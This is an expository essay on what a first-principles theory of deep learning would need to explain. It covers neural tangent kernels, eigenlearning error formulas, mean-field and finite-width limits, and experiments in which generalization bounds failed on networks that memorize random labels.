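# What counts as a first-principles explanation of deep neural networks

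## What is to be explained, and what first principles means here

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The weights start at random values, and a training algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Such networks now write code, translate between languages and classify images, but engineers still mostly have to build a new network and test it to find out how well it performs. A first-principles explanation would derive a network's behaviour from its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, without being fitted to measurements of that behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much such explanations can account for and what would count as evidence for one.

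### The four ingredients

Those four items specify a deep learning system completely, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input, say the pixels of a photograph, and θ is the list of all the adjustable numbers, the parameters. The data are n pairs of an input and a desired output, drawn from a source whose full distribution nobody knows. The objective, or loss, L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones. The learning rule in its simplest form is gradient descent:

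θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters after t steps. The gradient ∇L(θₜ) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the learning rate η scales the step. If the loss has slope 2 in some parameter and η is 0.1, that parameter drops by 0.2. The rule also needs a starting point, usually set by drawing each parameter at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Quantities that the engineer chooses before training, such as η and the width of that bell curve, are called hyperparameters.

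An experimenter can record every weight, every slope and every value of the loss, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than lack of access, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions and no one has yet found a simple description of real data.

The goal of training is generalization, which is how well the trained network does on new data from the same source, and a low loss on the training examples is only a means to it. Modern networks are typically overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. (*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a rougher definition, many more parameters than training examples.) Conventional wisdom held that such models should generalize badly,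 and a counting argument shows why. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an overparameterized network can typically express many orders of magnitude more functions that fit the training data but fail on new data than functions that succeed on both. Fitting the training data therefore cannot by itself explain generalization. The learning method must also have an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Besides identifying this bias, a theory has to show how it arises from the four ingredients and why it suits the data.

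### The explanation that already exists

In one sense, deep neural networks are already explained. Given the parameters and any input, one can compute the value of every unit in the network (its activation), the output, the loss, the slopes, and the exact amount by which every parameter will change. Repeating this for each step, starting from the initial random draw, gives the whole training run. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, grant that this is a perfect explanation in a trivial sense, since it predicts any observation about the network at that level of detail. It even satisfies the letter of the definition of a first-principles explanation, because it starts from the four ingredients and fits nothing.

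They object that the trivial explanation is not useful because it yields no general principles from which anyone could make practical advances. This objection rests on an openly pragmatic view of research, which values knowledge by what it leads to. Someone who rejects that view can still agree that the explanation is not useful. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much the error would fall with twice the data. With the trivial explanation, the only way to find out is to do the longer training run and measure the error, which a theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

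Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a meaningful understanding of a network has to be compact. They note that researchers can have all of a network's weights and operations and still be unable to say how it recognizes a cat. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, but nobody knows a similarly short list for Go. The physicist Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, makes the same point with GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes. Anyone with those parameters can run the model to find its output on a given input, but still can't explain why it produced that output, because individual weights are the wrong variables for an explanation.

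A short description is not necessarily an explanation, however. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine a stenographer who copies Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand. The copy is much shorter, but it does not advance astronomy. A model passes the standard formal test for compression if its length, plus the length of the data given the model, is less than the length of the raw data. Good shorthand passes this test, but it does not capture how the positions depend on one another, so it cannot help predict next week's position of Venus, as Kepler's laws can. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding and should not be identified with it.

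A useful explanation must therefore add something to the step-by-step computation. It may compress the computation, generalize to networks nobody has trained yet, or give insight into which features of the setup matter. Insight is the easiest of these to fake. Thompson (2021) warns in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that feeling we understand something is a poor guide to whether we do, and that the true explanation of a complicated thing may itself be complicated.

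### Three targets

Thompson also draws on the idea from the philosophy of science that an explanation answers a why-question about some phenomenon, never about a whole object. "Explain neural networks" is therefore not yet a specific question, and it could mean at least three different ones.

One question is why overparameterized networks can generalize at all, given the counting argument. An answer has to show a source of inductive bias strong enough to outweigh the bad functions, which are the vast majority, and a simplified network on artificial data may be enough to show it. A more demanding question is why the networks people train on real photographs or text reach the error they do. Answering it requires a theory that covers real architectures and whatever structure the data have. A third question is why a particular network, with its particular weights, produced a particular answer.

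An explanation can account for one of these without helping to explain the others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) separates the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, and says that people often conflate the two. Practitioners mostly care about improvement. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) acknowledges that a few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal to them, but addresses the more basic question. The question of improvement concerns real networks on real data, since an improvement is a difference between two such networks. A theory may show convincingly why networks do far better than chance on photographs without explaining why one architecture beats another by three percentage points.

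A single trained network is another object of study. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, looks for the computations inside one model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines structure as compressibility and holds that a good explanation should expose the structure a model has learned. A theory of training does not automatically provide such an explanation, because one can understand the recipe for a network well and still hardly understand the trained result. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the recipe fits in a few pages of code, which students can understand, whereas the trained weights hold millions of numbers that came from the world through the data.

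### Derivation and empirical law

Kepler reduced two decades of Brahe's observations to three laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of a planet's period T grows as the cube of its average distance r from the Sun. These laws are empirical, meaning they are regularities found by fitting measurements. Kepler's procedure did not explain why the power had to be a cube.

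Newton's theory does explain it, and for a circular orbit the argument takes two lines. Gravity pulls a planet of mass m toward a Sun of mass M with force GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. To stay on a circle at speed v the planet needs a force mv²/r. Set the two equal, write the speed as 2πr/T, and the result is

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

The calculation produces the cube in Kepler's law without assuming it. It also shows that the constant in front depends on the mass of the central body, so the same formula covers the moons of Jupiter once Jupiter's mass replaces the Sun's. Because the calculation leaves out the pull of the other planets, it shows where Kepler's law will be slightly wrong.

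Deep learning has empirical laws comparable to Kepler's. The best known are the scaling laws, which describe how the loss on new data falls as a power of network size, amount of data and computation. Engineers use them to plan large training runs. But Simon and colleagues report that no framework can robustly predict the exponents from the properties of the data and the architecture across realistic settings, though some recent work has moved in that direction. Scaling laws are therefore something for a first-principles explanation to derive. In an interview published in April 2026 by Imbue, an AI company that funds some of this research, Simon said that when an exponent on somebody's plot looks like two, to within the error bars, the problem can pass to a theorist, and there often turns out to be a nice reason for that value.

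A first-principles derivation can use measured inputs. Newton's formula requires a measured value for the product GM. Similarly, a theory of networks may use measured statistics of the training data, because the data are one of the four ingredients. But a theory that takes the trained network's error as an input has not derived that error. Predicting the later course of a training run from measurements made early in the same run falls somewhere in between. Such a prediction can be impressive, but it uses part of the network's behaviour as an input.

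### Seven demands on a theory

Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect, by analogy with the branches of physics that deal with motion, because training moves a network through the space of its possible parameters. They want the theory to meet seven criteria.

1. It should be fundamental, proceeding logically from a first-principles description of training.
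2. It should be mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements.
3. It should be predictive, with claims that simple and repeatable measurements support.
4. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single picture.
5. It should be intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity.
6. It should be useful: less tuning of hyperparameters, tools for designing datasets, foundations for work on AI safety.
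7. It should be humble, solid in what it describes and explicit about where it breaks down.

A first-principles explanation must be fundamental. Theorists may make interim assumptions about a network's weights, dynamics or performance, but they must eventually explain those assumptions from first principles. Suppose a theory assumes that the weights barely move during training, and then derives the correct error on new data. Theorists must still explain why the weights barely move. Without this rule, they could fit a theory to a known result by choosing whichever assumption reproduced it.

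Some of the seven conflict. A comprehensive picture tends to become less simple as it covers more, so the proposal gives up detail, on the ground that a map as detailed as the world would be useless. The list does not specify which details can be left out. Results are also often useful before anyone can explain them from fundamentals. Scaling laws, for example, guide decisions about expensive training runs, though nobody can yet derive their exponents. A mathematical theory will also struggle with some of the questions that matter for safety. Simon and colleagues concede that a quantitative mechanics will be too low-level to explain, on its own, what a network's internal states mean.

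Humility also creates a tension. The paper says its theory will probably fail in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and accepts this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. But exact derivations are easiest to get in handcrafted cases, and a footnote in the same paper raises the possibility that any complete theory must cover them. The wording on prediction requires agreement with measurement but doesn't specify whether the prediction must come first. A theory could therefore meet the requirement entirely through retrodiction, by deriving results that were already known.

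### Why a simple theory might exist at all

Roberts gives a reason to hope that an explanation can meet these seven demands. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible images of nine black or white pixels, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into two classes. That is about 10¹⁵⁴, compared with some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If every sorting were equally likely, a learner could do no better than memorize. Learning works because the sortings people care about are far from typical. The label "cat", for instance, correlates with whiskers and pointed ears.

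Roberts argues that physics is simple for the same reason. In the most general theory of 100 tiny magnets that can each point up or down, every group of magnets has its own interaction strength, which makes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ numbers to measure, or about 10³⁰. Such a theory is a look-up table, with about as many parameters as there are possible experiments, so it predicts nothing. If the magnets interact only in pairs, 4,950 numbers remain. If they are also arranged in a line where only neighbours interact, there are about 100. If the strength is also the same everywhere along the line, there is only one, and measuring it is enough to predict the results of a huge range of experiments. Roberts calls these restrictions sparsity, locality and translation invariance. Together they reduce the count for N components from 2ᴺ to a number that doesn't grow with N, and our universe appears to obey them.

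To generalize, neural networks would also have to be sparse in some suitable set of variables. Roberts looks for those variables in the correlations between a network's outputs on different inputs. These correlations become very simple in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but he judges that limit too simple because the features a network uses are then fixed before training starts.

The fact that networks learn shows that their tasks have structure, but not that this structure is short enough for a person to write down. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that the available methods could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. That is far fewer than millions, but a description of that length is still not a theory. Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of a capable system's knowledge is simply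 a collection of facts. For example, no principle would let anyone deduce that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns and children often hold them.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubt the common comparison with a gas, which temperature and pressure describe well. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unique and bear traces of the animal's whole life. Their objection is to theories of the brain, but their reasons also apply to the units of a trained network, since training gives each unit its own weights. The objection does not rule out a simple theory of the training process, or of averages over many weights and many examples, and Simon and colleagues mostly hope to derive such averages.

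## Deriving network behaviour from the training setup

Nobody can solve the equations of a full training run on paper, so theorists who want to derive a network's behaviour replace the network with something simpler. This is usually either a limit, in which a quantity such as the number of units per layer grows without bound, or a model simple enough that its equations have an exact solution. The results hold for the simplified version, and whether they also hold for the trained network depends on the simplification.

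### From gradient steps to kernels

Training adjusts parameters, but a theory of generalization has to track outputs. Take a network with one output and the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the desired output for the training input xᵢ. A gradient step moves the parameters by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output at x, one for each parameter. A small movement Δθ changes the output at any other input x by roughly ∇f(x)·Δθ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Together these give

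Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K is a kernel, which takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. This number is large when changing the same parameters moves the output at both inputs in the same direction. Suppose the output at x₁ is 0.5 too low, the learning rate is 0.1 and K(x, x₁) is 2. The correction at x₁ then raises the output at x by 0.1, even if x never appeared in training. If K(x, x₁) were zero, the correction would not affect the output at x.

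Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The kernel is hard to use in an ordinary network because the slopes depend on the parameters, so it starts out random and changes at every training step. Knowing it throughout training requires training the network. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel is no longer random and the kernel stays constant during training.

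A count for a network with one hidden layer shows why. Let the output be

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

with N hidden units, weights aⱼ and wⱼ, and a nonlinear function σ. The factor 1/√N keeps a sum of N random terms from growing with N. It also makes the slope for each weight about 1/√N in size, and training moves each weight by about 1/√N. One weight therefore contributes about 1/N to the change in the output, and N such contributions, all pushing the same way, add up to a change of order one. With 10,000 units each weight moves by about 0.01, yet the function can change completely. And if the weights hardly move, the slopes hardly change, so the kernel stays as it was at the start.

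The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights. The proof that the kernel stays constant during training assumes a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the popular ReLU function max(0, z). Jacot and colleagues remark that this assumption simplifies the proof but does not seem to be necessary.

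Once the kernel is constant, training on the squared loss has an exact outcome. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, writes it as

f̂(x) = K(x, D) K(D, D)⁻¹ y

Here K(x, D) is the row of similarities between x and the n training inputs, K(D, D) is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the desired outputs. The formula leaves out the random function that the network computes before training. With a single training example it reduces to f̂(x) = y₁ K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), so if x is half as similar to x₁ as x₁ is to itself, the prediction is y₁/2. With more examples, the inverse of K(D, D) accounts for the similarities among them, so the prediction passes through every training point. This method is kernel regression, which statisticians understood long before anyone connected it with deep networks. The formula contains neither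 the individual training steps nor any measurement of a trained network.

### Predicting the test error

The regression formula gives the prediction for one particular training set. To get the expected error, theorists break the kernel into its eigenfunctions. If φᵢ is an eigenfunction, averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives φᵢ(x) multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue λᵢ. If the inputs lie on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and slow waves generally have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error along φᵢ shrinks during training as e^(−λᵢt), so the network learns the slow waves first.

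Any target function is a sum Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, and Σᵢ vᵢ² is its power, the average of its square. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability Lᵢ of an eigenfunction as the average overlap between φᵢ and the function that the regression learns when φᵢ itself is the target. It runs from 0, for a function the regression misses completely, to 1, for one it learns perfectly. Their result is

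Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

where κ is the positive number that satisfies

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

The ridge δ is a penalty that keeps the regression from fitting the training data exactly, and δ = 0 means an exact fit. The number κ works as a threshold: the regression learns eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues lie far above κ and misses those far below, and κ falls as the training set grows. The expected squared error on new data is then

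E = E₀ (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

with ε² the variance of the noise in the labels. The factor E₀ measures overfitting. It multiplies whatever part of the target the regression has missed, because the regression mistakes that part for something it can learn.

Suppose there are 100 eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues λ, 40 training examples, no ridge and no noise. The condition on κ becomes 40 = 100 λ/(λ + κ), so each eigenfunction has learnability 0.4 and κ is 1.5λ. The overfitting factor is 40/(40 − 100 × 0.4²) = 5/3. The expected error is therefore 5/3 × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.6 times the target's power.

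An elementary argument gives the same number. Let the inputs be 100 equally likely points. A kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues on these points has zero similarity between any two different points, so nothing the network learns at one point carries over to another. After training on 40 different points, the network is right on those 40 and outputs zero on the other 60, so its average squared error over all 100 points is 0.6 of the power. The network only memorizes, because a kernel with equal eigenvalues has no inductive bias.

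If ten of the eigenvalues are instead a thousand times larger than the other ninety, the same equations give those ten functions a learnability of nearly 1 and the other ninety about 1/3 each. A target composed of the first ten functions has almost no error after 40 examples. For a target composed of the other ninety, the error rises from 0.6 of the target's power to about 0.89. In both examples the learnabilities add up to 40, the number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that this always holds exactly for kernel regression without a ridge, so one function can gain learnability only if others lose it. In this limit, the theory therefore explains how overparameterized networks can generalize. They do well on targets that match the top eigenfunctions of their kernel, and the architecture and the distribution of inputs determine which functions those are.

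The equations also predict failures. When the fit is exact, more data can make the result worse. With 100 equal eigenvalues, E₀ rises from 5/3 at 40 examples to 100 at 99 examples, and the error includes the label noise multiplied by E₀. Another failure is on parity, the task of reporting whether the number of +1s in a string of d entries, each +1 or −1, is odd or even. The kernel of a fully connected network gives this function so small a share of the learnability that, for odd d, reaching an error of 0.25 takes at least a quarter of all 2ᵈ possible strings, where always answering zero has an error of 1.

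The conservation of learnability is a theorem, but the formulas for Lᵢ and E are not. Their derivation assumes that replacing the eigenfunctions, evaluated on random data, with independent draws from a bell curve does not change the error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues therefore call it nonrigorous. Sollich had already derived the error estimate in 2001 for a closely related method. Simon, Dickens and colleagues contributed a much simpler derivation and the interpretation in terms of learnability.

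### The match with finite networks

To test the formulas, Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. Some tasks were synthetic, with inputs on a circle, a sphere or the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Others used pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The predicted learnabilities and errors agreed well with the measured ones in every case. In one experiment they also varied the width, and the agreement remained good down to 20 units. In a separate test on ten points of a circle, the learnabilities added up to the number of training examples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks.

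This is strong evidence for a derivation that fits nothing to the networks' behaviour. But the coefficients vᵢ describe the true target function, so the formula requires the right answers in advance, which is why some theorists call it the "omniscient" risk estimator. For images, Simon, Dickens and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from about 10,000 labelled examples, which takes roughly as much computation as running the kernel regression once. The derivation still counts as first-principles because data are one of the four ingredients. It explains a network's error on a known task, but it is little help to an engineer forecasting the error on a new one.

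Simon, Dickens and colleagues did not run larger tests. They cite 2022 work in which similar equations closely predicted kernel regression on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, using kernels taken from ResNets, a standard image architecture. That result supports the step from kernel to error formula, but does not show how closely the ResNets themselves follow their kernels.

### Features that stay fixed and features that move

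The counting argument that makes infinite width tractable also shows that networks in this limit don't learn new features, meaning the patterns their hidden units respond to. If each weight moves by only 1/√N, each hidden unit's activation on a given photograph also changes by about 1/√N, which goes to zero as the width N goes to infinity. Theorists call such training lazy, because the features stay as the random initial weights set them and training only finds a better way to combine them.

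In the neural tangent kernel limit, the features do not change during training, but the lower layers still contribute to learning. Jacot and colleagues split the limiting kernel into a part due to the last layer and a part due to the layers below, and the second part does not vanish. Each weight change in the lower layers is negligible, but together the changes are significant. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates the case when it describes this as a limit in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

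The lazy limit, which treats a network as having a fixed kernel, errs mainly in predicting how many examples a task needs. Suppose the inputs have a thousand coordinates and the target depends on only one direction among them. A network whose weights can turn toward that direction has an advantage over one with a fixed kernel, which cannot favour it. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved for several such targets that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods, and predictions from the lazy limit are often too pessimistic.

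A different limit restores the features. Divide the output by N instead of √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

The output's slope with respect to each weight is now only about 1/N, so each weight must move by an order-one amount to change the output by an order-one amount. This requires a learning rate that grows with N.

| | Output divided by √N | Output divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 1/√N |
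| Slope for one weight | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Movement of one weight | 1/√N | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Change in one hidden unit | 1/√N | 1 |

This is the mean-field limit, named after a method in physics that replaces the forces among many particles with a single average field. Theorists track the distribution of the units' weights instead of each unit, and when N is infinite this distribution evolves smoothly and without randomness. Several groups worked this out around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. By 2021 others had extended the scaling to any depth, which also gave engineers a way to carry hyperparameters over from small networks to large ones.

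In exchange, theorists give up the closed formula for the error, because the kernel now evolves with the features. There is no fixed set of eigenvalues to put into the formula, and the result depends on the data in more complicated ways.

Which of the two limits describes a network depends on the scale of its output, not just its width. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and co-workers in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller one with three. They vary only α, a constant that multiplies the network's output. With α = 30, the network is lazy, meaning that the loss falls while the weights hardly move. With α = 0.1, it learns features, as the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the small network uses.

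### Finite width as a correction

Roberts considers the infinite-width limit too simple, so he keeps the 1/√N scaling but works with finite width. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin start from the infinitely wide network and add corrections for finite width, as physicists do when they treat weak forces between particles as small adjustments to a theory without forces.

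In an infinitely wide network, the outputs before training follow a bell curve over the random draws of the initial weights. Each layer of a finite network adds a small deviation from this curve, and the total deviation grows with the ratio of depth to width. This ratio is 0.01 for five layers of 500 units and 0.1 for fifty such layers. A calculation that keeps only the first correction omits terms of about the square of the ratio, up to constant factors, which is 0.0001 for the shallower network and 0.01 for the deeper one.

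The first correction to the infinite-width limit is enough to restore feature learning. According to Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), which announced the book, a network's ability to learn representations is proportional to its depth-to-width ratio. At infinite width this ratio is zero, and the features don't change during training. Roberts and colleagues also estimate the ratio at which they expect networks to be most useful, and explain how residual connections, which let signals skip layers, allow much deeper networks to stay near it. The book mostly treats the simplest architecture, the multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

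The finite-width and mean-field accounts give different predictions for what happens when a network is widened without being deepened, because they concern different ways of making it larger. The finite-width account uses 1/√N scaling, under which feature learning fades as the width grows, so features are a finite-size effect. With the 1/N scaling of the mean-field account, features survive at any width. Which account applies depends on how the engineer sets the output scale and the learning rates, both of which are documented. One commenter under the LessWrong post, a self-described fan of the book, guesses that mean field is the more relevant description but adds that he has not studied it enough to compare.

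### Solvable models with moving features

Instead of taking a limit, theorists can keep the nonlinear training and simplify the function. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them, so it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Its training is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Saxe and co-workers solved the equations in 2014 for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably aligned initial weights. With two layers, the task splits into independent components. If a component has strength s in the data and strength u in the network, then

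du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The component u grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If two components start at u = 0.001, one with s = 4 and the other with s = 1, the stronger reaches half its final value at time 1.04, when the weaker is still below 0.01. The weaker reaches its halfway point at time 3.45. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u and both components would reach their halfway points at almost the same time, so depth alone makes the network learn them in stages.

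Ordinary nonlinear networks, like deep linear ones, often learn simple functions before complex ones. This does not favour the deep linear model over the lazy limit, which also predicts that the top eigenfunctions come first. In the lazy limit, the order arises because each component of the error decays at its own fixed rate, with no change in the hidden features. The shape of the learning curve would be better evidence, since the deep linear model predicts a plateau followed by a sudden rise, while the lazy limit predicts a decay that is steepest at the start.

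Simon and colleagues survey recently solved models that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters. In 2025 several groups obtained exact asymptotic errors, training dynamics and scaling laws for two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. Others solved simplified versions of networks that learn modular arithmetic and of attention, the component that lets language models relate distant words. Work continuing into 2026 describes how the first layer's weights come to amplify the few directions that matter for a task. Each result depends on strong assumptions about the data, often that inputs are drawn from a bell curve, and Simon and colleagues conclude that "no unified framework has emerged".

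The lazy limit is still relevant to networks that learn features. The same survey cites evidence, some from 2025, that fine-tuning a language model (briefly training an already trained model on a new task) takes place close to the linearized regime. The kernel formulas may therefore describe this late stage of training but not the earlier stage that produced the features.

### From the idealized network to the real one

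Simon summarizes the derivation behind eigenlearning as a chain: a finite network approximately equals an infinite one, which equals kernel regression. The second step is a theorem, but the first requires the network to be wide enough, and a result about the infinite-width limit doesn't specify how wide that is. Simon answers this with experiments, which show the infinite-width results setting in at widths of only a few hundred.

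Simon and colleagues find reason for optimism in the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which still describes real gases accurately. Meta AI uses the same law to caution that infinite width is a starting point for analysis and often bears little resemblance to real networks. The analogy doesn't settle which view is right. Physicists trust the gas law because they know when it fails, for instance at high pressure, and can calculate by how much.

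A limit also describes a sequence of ever larger networks, and any real network belongs to many such sequences. The 200-unit network in Chizat's experiment is a small member of both a lazy sequence and a feature-learning one. When two quantities grow together, the outcome can depend on their relative rates. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed, the network can fit its data perfectly, and the limit does not reproduce how the loss falls with model size. To capture that, theorists must let data and parameters grow in proportion. In very deep residual networks, they can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. The two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

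Simon and colleagues call the belief behind much of this work the "Discretization Hypothesis". It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely, but they do say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if nothing else could provide that benefit. Feature learning looked like such a benefit when the only known infinite limit was the lazy one. The mean-field limit removed this objection because its infinitely wide networks do learn features. Adopting the new limit was legitimate because it has testable consequences, but the hypothesis would be untestable if theorists could always answer a failure by finding another limit.

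Under the LessWrong post, two commenters disagree about how anyone could know that such an approximation is good. Their example is singular learning theory, which concerns Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent and relies on formulas that become more accurate as the number of examples grows. One commenter defends such expansions because they have succeeded throughout applied mathematics, and argues that theory alone cannot establish when they are valid, so "you have to actually do experiments". The other replies that there are at least two alternatives: estimating whether the neglected terms are really smaller in the cases of interest, and working out some cases in full. He adds that an experiment may not measure what the experimenter thinks it measures.

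Suppose the exact quantity is log n + 20, and the approximation keeps only log n because the constant stops mattering as n goes to infinity. With natural logarithms, log n overtakes 20 only when n passes about 485 million, and anyone who can calculate the 20 can work this out without training a network. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* reports a similar case in a clean model whose behaviour in the limit is well understood. There, the limit starts to apply only when the amount of data is roughly exponential in the size of the model.

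The second commenter is right that calculation can settle some cases, and it is especially good at exposing bad approximations. It also helps with the depth-to-width expansion, where the size of the ratio gives a first estimate of the error. But a calculation applies only to the model it was done for. The first commenter is right about networks trained on photographs or text, because the neglected terms depend on a data distribution that nobody can write down. The bell-curve assumption behind eigenlearning shows both situations. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for certain high-dimensional settings, and others have shown that it does not quite hold in some noisy low-dimensional ones. For real images, the evidence is that the predictions are accurate for the architectures, datasets and output scales that people have tried.

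The data may be the hardest ingredient to idealize. An engineer can increase a network's width or depth and see whether a prediction improves, but there is no similar way to turn Gaussian inputs gradually into English text. A commenter on *Quick paper review*, an earlier LessWrong post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, calls the state of deep learning theory fairly impressive. But the commenter also sees the difficulty of connecting it to the most advanced language models as major evidence that the field needs theories centred on the data.

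## Experiments that ruled out proposed explanations

The kernel formulas calculate a network's error on a known task. Statistical learning theory, the older mathematical study of learning from examples, usually gives only an upper limit on the error. Most of these limits failed when researchers tested them on real networks, and the failures reveal conditions that any explanation of generalization has to meet.

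### What a generalization bound guarantees

A generalization bound guarantees that a function which fits the training examples will do nearly as well on new data, provided the learner chose it from a collection that is simple relative to the number of examples. The easiest case is a finite collection H that the theorist fixes before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples, every function h in H satisfies

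test error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The errors are the fractions of examples that h gets wrong, and |H| is the number of functions in the collection. Any single function has a small chance of looking much better on the training set than it really is. With more functions, it is more likely that at least one of them will, so the last term grows with |H|. It shrinks as n grows because luck averages out over more examples.

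Suppose H contains every network that fits in a file of b bits. Then |H| is 2ᵇ and ln|H| is about 0.69b. For a network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each and 50,000 training images, the last term is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this guarantee is correct but uninformative, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

For infinite collections, other measures of complexity replace ln|H|. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the collection can label in every possible way. The Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best function in the collection can match labels chosen by coin flips. Both were far too large for deep networks, but in the mid-2010s many theorists hoped to find a better measure by which networks would be simple.

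### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on data that contained nothing to learn. In one experiment they replaced every label with a random class. In others they kept the labels but scrambled the pixels of each image separately, or replaced the images with random noise. They did not change the architecture, the optimizer or the hyperparameters. These are their results for real images without any regularization, meaning without the usual measures against overfitting:

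| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The ImageNet network therefore memorized most of 1.28 million random labels, though nobody had tuned it to do so. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on LessWrong, memorizing took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, training error stayed at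 zero while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were learning the pattern that remained and memorizing the random labels.

These results rule out explanations that limit the gap between test error and training error without taking the labels into account. Let C be any such limit. It can depend on the architecture, the learning rule, the number of examples and even the images. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the small Inception network has a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.90, so a valid C must be at least 0.90. C has the same value for the true labels, because only the labels have changed. At best, it therefore guarantees a test error of no more than 90% for a network whose actual test error is 14%.

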